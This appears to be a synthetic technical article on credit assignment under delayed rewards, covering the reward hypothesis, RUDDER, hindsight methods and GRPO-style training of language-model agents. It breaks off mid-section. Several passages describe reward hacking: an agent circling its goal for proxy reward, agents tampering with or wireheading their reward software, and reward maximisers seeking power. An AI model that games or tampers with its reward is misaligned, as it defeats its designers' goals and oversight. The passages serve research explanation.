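# Learning utility functions from delayed external reward signals

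## Reward, value and utility, and what delay changes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that makes decisions) learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. It acts, its surroundings change, and at some point it receives a score from outside for what happened. In many tasks the score comes late and only once, as when a chess program learns only who won. Learning a utility function from a few late scores means using them to work out which outcomes are worth bringing about.

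In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter explain why an agent's reward should come from outside it. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that one goal, so they instead add a communication channel that carries the simplest signal they can find, one that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much of this signal as possible, and whoever runs the channel decides what the agent must do to receive it.

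### One game, one number

When a program learns chess with no feedback except the result, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the policy is the program's rule for picking moves. An episode is one game. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and 0 after every move that does not end the game. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use nearly the same scheme as an example of a domain where people can write down exactly what they care about. A player cares about protecting the queen only so far as it helps to win.

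The return from time t is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones possibly counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the move at time t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In chess every term but the last is zero, so discounting only shrinks the result according to how many moves remain. With γ = 0.99, a win on the fortieth move from now counts for 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68. With γ = 0.9 it counts for 0.016, so a win that far off is worth hardly more than a draw. Since every game ends, γ can be 1, and the chess numbers below use γ = 1.

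The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps to its policy: v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]. A second version gives the expected return after a particular move in that state. The agent has to estimate these values because it receives only rewards through the channel. A utility function scores outcomes or whole histories by how good they are, whether or not any signal reflects this. For the person who set up the chess program, a win has utility 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

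Suppose the program can either retreat its queen or sacrifice it to attack the king. After the retreat, it wins 50% of its games, draws 10% and loses 40%, so the move has a value of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. After the sacrifice, it wins 80% and loses 20%, so the move has a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both moves earn a reward of 0. The sacrifice has utility only because it makes a win more likely, and if the opponent finds the defence, the utility of that game is −1 regardless of the move's value.

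| Event | Reward | Value | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen retreats | 0 | 0.1 | none of its own |
| Queen sacrifice | 0 | 0.6 | none of its own |
| Checkmate by the program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A loss that the scoring software always records as a win | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Designers often blur the distinction between reward and value because rewarding progress gives the agent feedback before a late reward arrives. If the chess program also loses 0.9 whenever it loses its queen, the sacrifice returns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and the retreat returns 0.1, so the program learns to retreat and wins fewer games. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward without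 ever arriving.

Even a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour, although the proxy reward still favours states that people like. Van Roy shows this with a three-state example. The agent waits in a common state, with reward 0, until it gets a rare chance to leave. It then enters a stepping-stone state with reward −1, and from there it can go on to the goal, with reward M, before returning to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. An agent that always moves on earns 99 over a cycle of 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a proxy reward gives 5 at the stepping stone, because good things follow from it. Moving on earns 105/102 of proxy reward per step, about 1.03, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 on every step, the lowest average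 any policy can reach. The theorem behind the example covers proxies that, up to scale and shift, mix the true reward with the value function. For any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, this result occurs when M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

### Three difficulties

When a player makes forty moves and the only reward is the result of the game, the result doesn't show which moves caused it. This is the credit assignment problem. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits of information for all forty decisions, and a player can win despite a blunder on move 12. A learner can average the final results of many games (Monte Carlo learning) or correct each forecast towards the next one (temporal-difference learning). More games help with either method, because a move that usually leads to a loss will have a low average result.

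Playing more games helps much less when the learner must work out what the rewards imply about outcomes that were never rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin lay at the far right, so their rewards fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, and more training on those levels could not have shown which was correct. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that when the coin could lie anywhere, the standard agent in one level kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. Another agent, called ACE, formed both candidate reward functions, showed a person images of the two, and received one bit of feedback on which was correct.

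The reward signal may also be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that some texts treat the reward signal and the reward function as the same thing, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function, which defines the real goals. The distinction matters in the last row of the table, where a program receives 1 for a certain kind of loss. The program will learn to lose in that way, and further training will make it do so more reliably.

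An agent may also be able to influence the number. In practice, a reward function is software that turns information about the state into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) points out that an agent that maximises this number may have an incentive to tamper with the software or its output. Wireheading is when an agent alters its own reward or evidence without changing the outcome. These problems can also affect a prompt signal, but delay plausibly makes them worse because more events and machinery come between the outcome and the number.

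### The reward hypothesis and its critics

All of this assumes that some reward could express the goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated that assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that an agent can pursue whatever people mean by "goals and purposes" by maximising the total reward it receives on average, where each reward is a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from this claim. If the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. Silver and colleagues went further in 2021 and argued that knowledge, perception, language and generalisation can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* quotes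 the passage.

The usual first objection to using a single number as the reward is that it cannot represent several aims. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a robot taxi has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A defender can answer that the taxi makes some trade-off between these aims whenever it picks a speed, and that the reward only expresses that trade-off as a number.

Read one way, the hypothesis is trivially true. If the goal is a particular policy, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a reward of 1 for every action that matches it and −1 for any other will do. For chess, though, this would require the designer to know the right move in every position already. The harder question is about preferences over outcomes, and here Bowling and colleagues prove exactly when a Markov reward exists, that is, a reward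 which depends only on the agent's latest experience. The preferences must obey five axioms, of which the first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two others leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
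- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, base their objection on this theorem. A goal expressed as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms, and they doubt that this is always appropriate. Completeness rules out incomparable values, but happiness and justice may have no common measure, and neither may a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk, which they illustrate with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89%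 chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too.

The completeness objection seems weaker against a machine than against a theory of human values. An agent has to act, and whatever it does, it behaves as if it had ranked the options. The objection still shows that the designer may never have made that ranking and may not endorse it.

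Independence causes more practical trouble, because ordinary safety limits violate it. For example, a taxi might have to maximise its fares while keeping its expected risk at or below 2 units. The fast route earns 10 at a risk of 3, and the slow route earns 8 at a risk of 2. The slow route is better because only it meets the limit. If each route is mixed with an even chance of staying parked, at no fare and no risk, the preference reverses. The fast mixture has a risk of 1.5, which the limit allows, and earns 5, while the slow mixture earns 4. Bowling and colleagues work through a case with the same structure. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) finds a similar problem in biology. It accepts that having many drives is compatible with the hypothesis, since a fixed function can combine them into one number. The problem it identifies is that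 a drive may set a minimum to meet instead of a quantity to increase.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to understand which goals a scalar reward cannot express and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, though they don't argue for abandoning rewards.

### Turning a utility function into a reward function

If a task has a fixed end, any utility function over its histories can become a reward, as long as the reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new experience t after history h as the change in utility, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h). Over an episode, these rewards sum to the final utility because the intermediate terms cancel.

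In chess, only finished games have a utility. Armstrong's LessWrong post *utility versus reward function partial equivalence* uses that utility to define a reward for each step. The reward is the change in expected utility since the previous step, where the expectation assumes that any fixed reference policy plays the rest of the game. If the expected utility is 0 after the opening, 0.1 before the queen sacrifice, 0.6 after it and 1 at checkmate, the rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1, the utility of the win. An agent that maximises these rewards chooses the same policies as one that maximises the utility.

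A Markov reward, which has no memory of earlier steps, cannot express some tasks. Suppose a courier robot can take road a or road b, and should return by a different road from the one it took out. The acceptable trips are a then b, and b then a. If the reward for each leg depends only on the road taken on that leg, the two acceptable trips together earn exactly as much as the two unacceptable ones, because both pairs of trips use each road once on each leg. The acceptable trips therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that such failures exist for each of the three types of task they study, and give efficient algorithms that construct a Markov reward if one exists and detect when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds exact conditions for three classes of task,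 including multi-objective and risk-sensitive ones. The courier's problem disappears once the state includes the outward road. Delayed judgements often raise the same problem because they grade a whole course of action, so a designer who wants a Markov reward must include the relevant past in the state.

The equivalence fails for tasks without an end. Armstrong shows that every bounded, discounted reward function still corresponds to a bounded utility function, but his construction in the other direction also requires that what the agent does after step m matter less and less to expected utility as m grows. For example, utility could be 1 if the agent always chooses action a and 0 if it chooses b even once. If the reference policy always chooses b, expected utility is 0 after every history, so the constructed reward is 0 everywhere, even though always choosing a has utility 1. A reward of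 1 for each a would make always choosing a the best policy. With discounting, however, it would rank choosing b only at step 1,000 above choosing b only at step 2, although both have utility 0.

Some utility functions over endless histories have no best policy. Suppose an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. It gets 0.9 for pressing at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give this example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study a version of AIXI, an idealised agent that learns with a mixture of hypotheses about its environment, in which a general utility function replaces the sum of rewards. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that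 a long enough beginning of a history nearly fixes its utility. They are partly motivated by safety, since an agent that maximises an external reward would arguably seek power whatever rewards its makers chose to give.

Reward numbers are partly arbitrary. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning alone and acquires one only through the preferences it helps to express. Scoring a win, draw and loss in chess as 10, 5 and 0 expresses the same preferences as scoring them 1, 0 and −1. Adding 0.1 after every move changes the preferences, because it rewards the program for long games.

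Armstrong's equivalences also hold only for an agent that can calculate expected utilities perfectly. To reward the queen sacrifice with 0.5 when it happens, someone must already know that it raises the expected result from 0.1 to 0.6. A program that receives only final results has to estimate that difference from the games it has played.

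## Spreading a late reward over earlier actions: RUDDER

Marvin Minsky stated the credit assignment problem in 1961. The simplest answer is to share the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions in a game gets a millionth. Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions were largely independent, and that programs built this way would be weak at solving problems.

Later authors have restated the problem many times. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects six of these versions and defines the task as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. It leaves open what credit is, though in practice most agents use the value of an action. The survey discusses three obstacles: effects can come late, different action sequences can lead to the same result, and many actions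 barely affect the result.

### Waiting for the result or using the next forecast

Suppose an agent passes through five states in a fixed order. It receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the fifth state and nothing before that. With no discounting, the true value of every state is 1, but the agent starts with an estimate V of 0 for each.

Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of the episode and then moves each estimate towards the return that actually followed:

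V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The learning rate α, here 0.1, sets how far the estimate moves. The return was 1 from every state, so all five estimates are 0.1 after one pass.

One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning updates each estimate as soon as the agent reaches the next state. Its target is the reward on that step plus the current estimate for the next state:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

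On the first pass only the fifth state's estimate changes, because every other state has a successor with an estimate of 0. On the second pass the fourth state's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the fifth's, which is now 0.1. Each later pass reaches one state further back along the chain.

| Pass | TD, state 1 | TD, state 2 | TD, state 3 | TD, state 4 | TD, state 5 | Monte Carlo, every state |
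| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 | 0.0523 | 0.3439 | 0.3439 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00046 | 0.00856 | 0.08146 | 0.40951 | 0.40951 |

After five passes, TD's estimate for the first state is only 0.00001. That estimate first exceeds one half on the seventh pass with Monte Carlo and on the forty-seventh with TD. A common remedy is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states that lets one prediction error update all of them. If the trace fades by a factor of 0.9 per step, the first state's estimate reaches 0.066 after one pass. In a chain of fifty states, it would reach only 0.0006 after one pass.

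TD has advantages that this chain does not show. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter predicting how long the drive home will take. If the commuter moves to a new office but joins the same highway, TD can combine the first few minutes of the new route with highway estimates from years of driving. Monte Carlo would estimate the new route's time from whole trips, including any delay behind a slow truck. TD also suits tasks where feedback is rare. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins describe a system that learned to balance a pole on a cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal, sent when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of the track. One part of the system used TD to turn that signal into a running evaluation of each decision. They trace the idea back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers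 program.

Monte Carlo looks good on the chain because nothing there is random. Suppose instead that an agent makes one choice, where the better option adds a point to its final score, and then a hundred coin tosses each add or subtract a point. The tosses give the final score a standard deviation of 10, ten times the one point at stake. To measure the difference between the two options with a standard error of half a point, the agent needs 800 episodes of each. With ten tosses, it would need 80 of each. Delay therefore hurts Monte Carlo mainly because noise builds up before the reward arrives.

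### Paying for changes in the forecast

RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) tries to remove the delay itself. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduces the method with the example of a shop that repairs and sells pocket watches. The owner knows the sale price of a certain brand but not the costs of repair and delivery, and wants to know whether the brand is worth repairing. Some delivery costs, such as packing, depend on the brand, while others depend on things like the weather. Averaging total costs mixes the two. A model trained on completed deliveries can learn how much bad weather adds to the cost and subtract it, so the owner can estimate the brand's own cost from fewer sales. In the coin-toss example, such a model would receive every toss as input and could subtract its effect.

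The method works in five steps:

1. The agent plays episodes, and a buffer keeps the most informative ones, such as those whose return the model forecast badly.
2. An LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next, reads each episode and learns to forecast its final return at every step.
3. Each step earns the change in the forecast, ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁.
4. If the last forecast differs from the actual return, a correction at the end makes up the difference.
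5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on these new rewards.

For example, an episode might have three steps and a final reward of 1. The network forecasts 0.2 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 1.0 after the third. The forecast starts at 0, so the three steps receive rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the actual return were 0.9, the correction would be −0.1.

The memory matters because any change in the forecast becomes a reward, even if the change is only an error. A network without memory must estimate the expected return from each state alone. It might forecast 0.80, 0.75 and 0.82 across three steps where nothing happened, and the agent would then lose 0.05 and gain 0.07. An LSTM tends to keep its forecast until it stores something new, and its errors on neighbouring steps are usually similar, so they mostly cancel when one forecast is subtracted from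 the next.

The first theorem in the paper states that the original task and the task with redistributed rewards have the same optimal policies. The new rewards in an episode always add up to the return the agent received, so every policy has the same expected return in both tasks. This holds even if the network forecasts badly, though a poor redistribution can slow learning. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find an optimal policy, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that convergence to one is hard to prove.

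The equality also requires that rewards are not discounted, because a discounted reward counts for more when it moves to an earlier step. Discounting is itself a crude way to assign credit. As *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out, it gives actions close to the reward a stronger signal than distant ones, whether or not they contributed more to the outcome.

### When no future reward remains

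Among all the redistributions that keep the optimal policies, the fastest to learn from are those that leave nothing to wait for. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a redistribution as optimal if, after every action, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. Write Q(s, a) for the expected final return after action a in state s of the original task. Their second theorem shows that the condition holds exactly when the average reward for a step is the change in this value:

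E[Rₜ₊₁ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The queen sacrifice raises the expected result from 0.1 to 0.6, so the move receives a reward of 0.5 immediately. The program then wins 80% of the time, for a further reward of 0.4, and loses 20% of the time, for a reward of −1.6. These later rewards average to zero, so the program can judge the sacrifice by averaging the move's own reward and ignoring the rest of the game. Armstrong's construction assigns the same rewards, but RUDDER learns the expected results from finished games.

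Good luck also raises the forecast. If the opponent blunders, the program's next move gets reward for it. This does no harm when the redistribution is optimal. The third theorem shows that the average reward for an action is then Q(s, a) − ψ(s), where ψ(s) depends on the state but not on the action. A blunder therefore raises the reward for every reply by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice between them.

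Potential-based reward shaping, an older technique, also rewards changes in a score that someone assigns to each state, and it also preserves the optimal policies. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that it differs by leaving the original late reward in place, so the agent still has to propagate that reward back to the early actions. This criticism would not apply if the score equalled the true value of each state. The final shaping reward would then cancel the late reward on average, but a designer who had those values would have little need for the agent to learn.

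### Explaining away

In many tasks the final state contains everything needed to predict the reward. Suppose an agent picks up a key on step 3 and opens a door with it on step 50. A flag in the state turns on when the agent picks up the key and stays on to the end. A network could predict the return perfectly by reading the flag only at the last step. Its prediction would then jump on step 50, and picking up the key would get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining away problem, because the later state accounts for the reward without reference to the action that caused it.

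To address this, RUDDER shows the network the differences between consecutive states. The key flag then appears only on step 3, when it changes, and the network has to store that event in memory to predict the return. RUDDER also penalises prediction errors at every step as well as at the end, which helps the network register important events early.

The network also needs completed episodes, because its training target is the final return, which is known only when the episode ends. This target lets it learn from what actually happened instead of averaging over all possible futures. But an endless task has no final return, and long episodes take a lot of computation to train on. As a compromise for Atari games, RUDDER splits play into chunks of 512 steps and uses the agent's own value estimate for the return beyond each chunk.

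The completed episodes must also differ in their returns. If the agent never wins, every episode returns 0, so always predicting 0 is correct and there is nothing to redistribute. RUDDER therefore has a separate exploration strategy to make the first late reward more likely. This strategy wasn't enough for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for its rare rewards, where agents with and without RUDDER both finished with a score of 0.

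### The experiments of 2018

One of the artificial tasks closely resembles the coin-toss example. The agent's first action decides whether it gets a bonus. Whatever it does after that, it moves at random through states that add to or subtract from its score, and it receives the total only at the end. This table shows how many episodes each method needed, on average over 100 trials, before it reliably chose the better first action. The Q-learning agent is a TD method with eligibility traces.

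| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

At a delay of 50 steps, Monte Carlo needed about 73,000 episodes and RUDDER about 3,900. The trials varied widely, with a standard deviation for Monte Carlo almost as large as its average, but the gap is far too big to be due to chance.

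RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay here, which is the most important result in the table. The paper also describes the speed-up as exponential in the delay, but these figures don't support that. Exponential growth would multiply the learning time by the same factor for every ten steps of added delay. For Q-learning, that factor falls from 2.6 to 1.8, and Monte Carlo's learning time grows roughly in proportion to the delay, which is broadly consistent with the coin-toss calculation.

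Another task tests how quickly a method learns to credit early actions for a late reward. The agent moves on a grid for 20 steps. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other first two moves gain 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER solved this in about 1,050 episodes, the best shaping method in about 36,000, and Q-learning in about 187,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo out of this comparison and acknowledge that it would solve the task very quickly, since later events add no noise to the score. The result therefore shows an advantage specifically over TD and shaping methods.

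Atari video games were a standard test of reinforcement learning at the time. The researchers added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and trained agents on 52 games, with three runs per game. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23, a split that coin tosses could easily produce. The picture is better in the four games that the researchers picked out for their delayed rewards:

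| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, RUDDER rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen, which earns no points in itself. In Bowling it rewarded the actions that guided the ball towards the pins, although the game gives points only at the end of a turn.

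RUDDER also sharply lowered the final score in some games, from about 103,000 to 23,000 in Gopher and from 32,000 to 15,000 in Hero. The researchers blame most of the failures on the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert and suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk. The theorem about optimal policies doesn't rule out these failures, because it covers which policies are optimal, not which ones an agent reaches after 200 million frames.

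### Other ways to find the action that mattered

A forecast can rise because of an event that accompanies success without causing it. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tests for causes directly by counting how often each part of the state changes after each action. The method keeps the parts whose changes depend on the action and averages the returns for the decisions that produced those changes. On a version of the watch-repair task with a delay of 50 steps, it reached 95% correct decisions after an average of 1,532 episodes, compared with 3,327 for a reimplementation of RUDDER. The test is feasible because the task has few state variables and all of them are visible. For an agent that worked in natural language, Selvakumar had to replace the test with a rule of thumb.

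Temporal value transport relies on the agent's memory. If an agent recalls an earlier moment because it needs information from it, that moment was probably important, so the method sends some of the value at the time of recall back to the actions taken at the earlier moment. For example, an agent that has to remember the colour of a door it saw long ago would get credit for having looked at it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that the method adds this value to the real reward, so it does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same, and it does not bring expected future rewards close to zero.

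Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns how probable each earlier action was given what happened later, and compares this with how often the policy chooses that action overall. Suppose the chess program sacrifices its queen in half of its games and retreats in the other half. It wins 80% of the games with the sacrifice and 50% of the others, so it wins 65% overall. Of the games it wins, 0.40/0.65, or about 62%, contain the sacrifice. The ratio of 62% to 50% is about 1.23, and multiplying the overall winning rate of 65% by this ratio gives the 80% winning rate for the sacrifice. If the move made no difference, the ratio would be 1. One advantage of the method is that a single game provides evidence about both moves, including the one the program didn't play.

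If the outcome is the complete final position, a move can get credit whether or not it helped. The position may reveal which move the program played, perhaps because the queen is missing, and the hindsight probability of that move is then close to 1. Selvakumar describes a later method, COCOA, which reduces this error by conditioning on a learned description of the rewarding event instead of the state in which it occurred. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence that a move helped. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that knowing how an episode ended doesn't by itself separate luck from causal contribution.

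Most later return decomposition methods drop the step-by-step forecast and learn a reward function whose values add up to the final score, or return. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) review several versions in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*. One fits a reward for every state and action so that the sum over an episode matches its return as closely as possible. Another does this on random samples of steps, which reduces the computation needed for long episodes. A third spreads the return evenly over the episode, so good steps can be distinguished from bad ones only by averaging over many episodes. Lin and colleagues' own method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at an arbitrary point and learns a reward for each part so that the two add up to the episode's return. In their tests on simulated robots and mazes, it learned faster and scored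 higher than the earlier methods.

These methods generally assume that the final score is a sum of rewards for separate steps. Lin and colleagues consider this true in most cases, but the courier robot that should return by a different road is an exception. Suppose an acceptable trip scores 1 and an unacceptable one scores 0. If each leg's reward depends only on the road taken on that leg, the closest fit gives every trip a total of 0.5, so the robot learns nothing from it. A forecaster with a memory can solve this by predicting 0.5 after the outward leg and 1 or 0 after the return, so the second leg earns 0.5 for the right road and loses 0.5 for the wrong one. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's principle to language models that write out their reasoning before a final answer earns a score.

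### A wrong reward stays wrong

Redistribution avoids the mistake in the bicycle experiment, where an agent earned reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles. Under RUDDER, the agent earns reward when riding towards the goal raises the forecast and loses the same amount when riding away lowers it, so a full circle earns nothing. The bicycle experiment added a reward for progress on top of the real one, whereas RUDDER only moves the real reward to earlier steps.

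RUDDER can't correct a reward that is wrong. Suppose again that the scoring software records one kind of loss as a win, so that the program receives 1 for a game with a utility of −1. RUDDER's network learns to forecast the recorded results. If the program makes a move that leads to this loss nine times out of ten, the forecast might rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the program would immediately receive 0.8 for the blunder. It would therefore learn to lose in this way sooner than it would have from the results of whole games.

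This follows from the first theorem. The redistributed rewards in each game add up to the recorded result, so any policy that was optimal under the faulty scoring is still optimal. Newer methods have the same property. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* calls its redistribution conservative because it changes the timing of the reward but not its total. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which applies redistribution to conversations, shows that the added terms cancel, leaving each conversation's total reward unchanged.

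To correct the fault, a method would have to change the total reward for the misrecorded games, and then the theorem would no longer apply. Someone would also have to identify those games by looking at the board, because a real win and a misrecorded loss are both recorded as 1.

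## Language-model agents that are scored once, at the end of a task

Much of the work on delayed rewards in 2025 and 2026 has concerned language models that act as agents. The agent reads a task and writes text that ends in a command, such as a search query, a click or an edit to a file. It then reads the command's output and writes the next command. When it stops, a program checks the result and returns one number, usually indicating pass or fail. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that coding agents are typically checked by running the final patch, which makes it hard to identify useful steps in a failed attempt or redundant steps in a successful one.

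Most of the experiments below use two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent reads text descriptions of rooms and does household chores, such as finding a cup, heating it and putting it in a cabinet, usually within 50 steps. In WebShop, the agent must find a product that matches a written request, choose the right options and buy it, usually within 15 steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure in both environments, and subtracts 0.1 for an invalid command.

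### Eight attempts at the same task

An agent could learn a value for each state by training a second network alongside the first. PPO does this, but for a language model the second network is large and expensive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. The model attempts the same task several times, typically eight, and each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

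advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and a failing one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. A reward of 10 for a pass would give the same advantages, because the average and the standard deviation would also be ten times larger. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a passing attempt more likely, and every token in a failing attempt less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

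If a passing agent opened the same empty drawer three times before it found the cup, each of those steps gets +1.73, the same as heating the cup. An agent that found and heated the cup but put it in the wrong cabinet gets −0.58 for every step. Over many groups, these mistakes partly cancel. A step that appears equally often in passing and failing attempts gets no net push, since two advantages of +1.73 offset six of −0.58. Like Monte Carlo learning, GRPO therefore assigns credit that is roughly right on average but noisy, and noisier in long attempts.

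When all eight attempts have the same result, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing about the task from that group. This happens often. An agent that passes 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, saw every attempt fail in 9 of their first 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of the first 16 on WebShop. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, reported that 59–64% of groups in their early ALFWorld runs had the same result on every attempt.

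GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) adds a second comparison. When several attempts reach the same state, it compares the outcomes that followed each action taken there. Most of the newer methods use GiGPO as a baseline.

### Judging steps after the outcome: HCAPO

HCAPO (Tan and colleagues) is a version of hindsight credit assignment that gets the hindsight probability of each action from the agent's own language model. It adds the successful outcome to the prompt and has the model compute the probability of the words in each past action. This step takes only about 8% of the training time because the model generates no new text.

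HCAPO divides each action's score by the average score in that attempt and limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.8, so the ratios are 1.125, 0.75 and 1.125, and the 0.75 is raised to 0.8. HCAPO then multiplies the discounted final reward by the ratio, standardises the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

These judgements can only distinguish between steps in successful attempts. A failed attempt has a reward of 0, and any ratio times 0 is 0, so HCAPO can't identify the step that caused the failure. In a successful attempt, HCAPO discards negative corrections, so opening the empty drawer keeps its +1.73 while the useful steps get more.

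HCAPO's ratio also departs from the original method by dividing by the average score of the attempt's actions rather than by the policy's ordinary probability of choosing the action. A routine command that the model would almost always write could therefore get extra credit even if it contributed nothing.

Tan and colleagues themselves found a different fault. The model easily recognised the final cleaning of an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to the walking and opening that had to come first. Discounting adds to this problem because their discount factor of 0.95 shrinks a step's value by about a third over eight steps. Averaging each step's value with that of the next step raised success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% for one with 1.5 billion.

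Without that averaging, HCAPO beat GRPO on ALFWorld by 13.8 points with the larger model and 14.2 with the smaller. On WebShop the gains were 7.7 and 11.7 points. GiGPO had already achieved most of these gains, and HCAPO beat it by 0.3 to 3.5 points. On questions that the agent answers with a search engine in at most four turns, HCAPO averaged 48.3% with the larger model and GiGPO averaged 47.2%.

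### Counting which states led to success: GraphHCA

The hindsight ratio needs no judgement from a model if an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, as Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show. They also assume that the chance of success depends only on the present state. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is then the probability of success from the next state divided by the probability of success from the current one. Its logarithm is the credit for the step:

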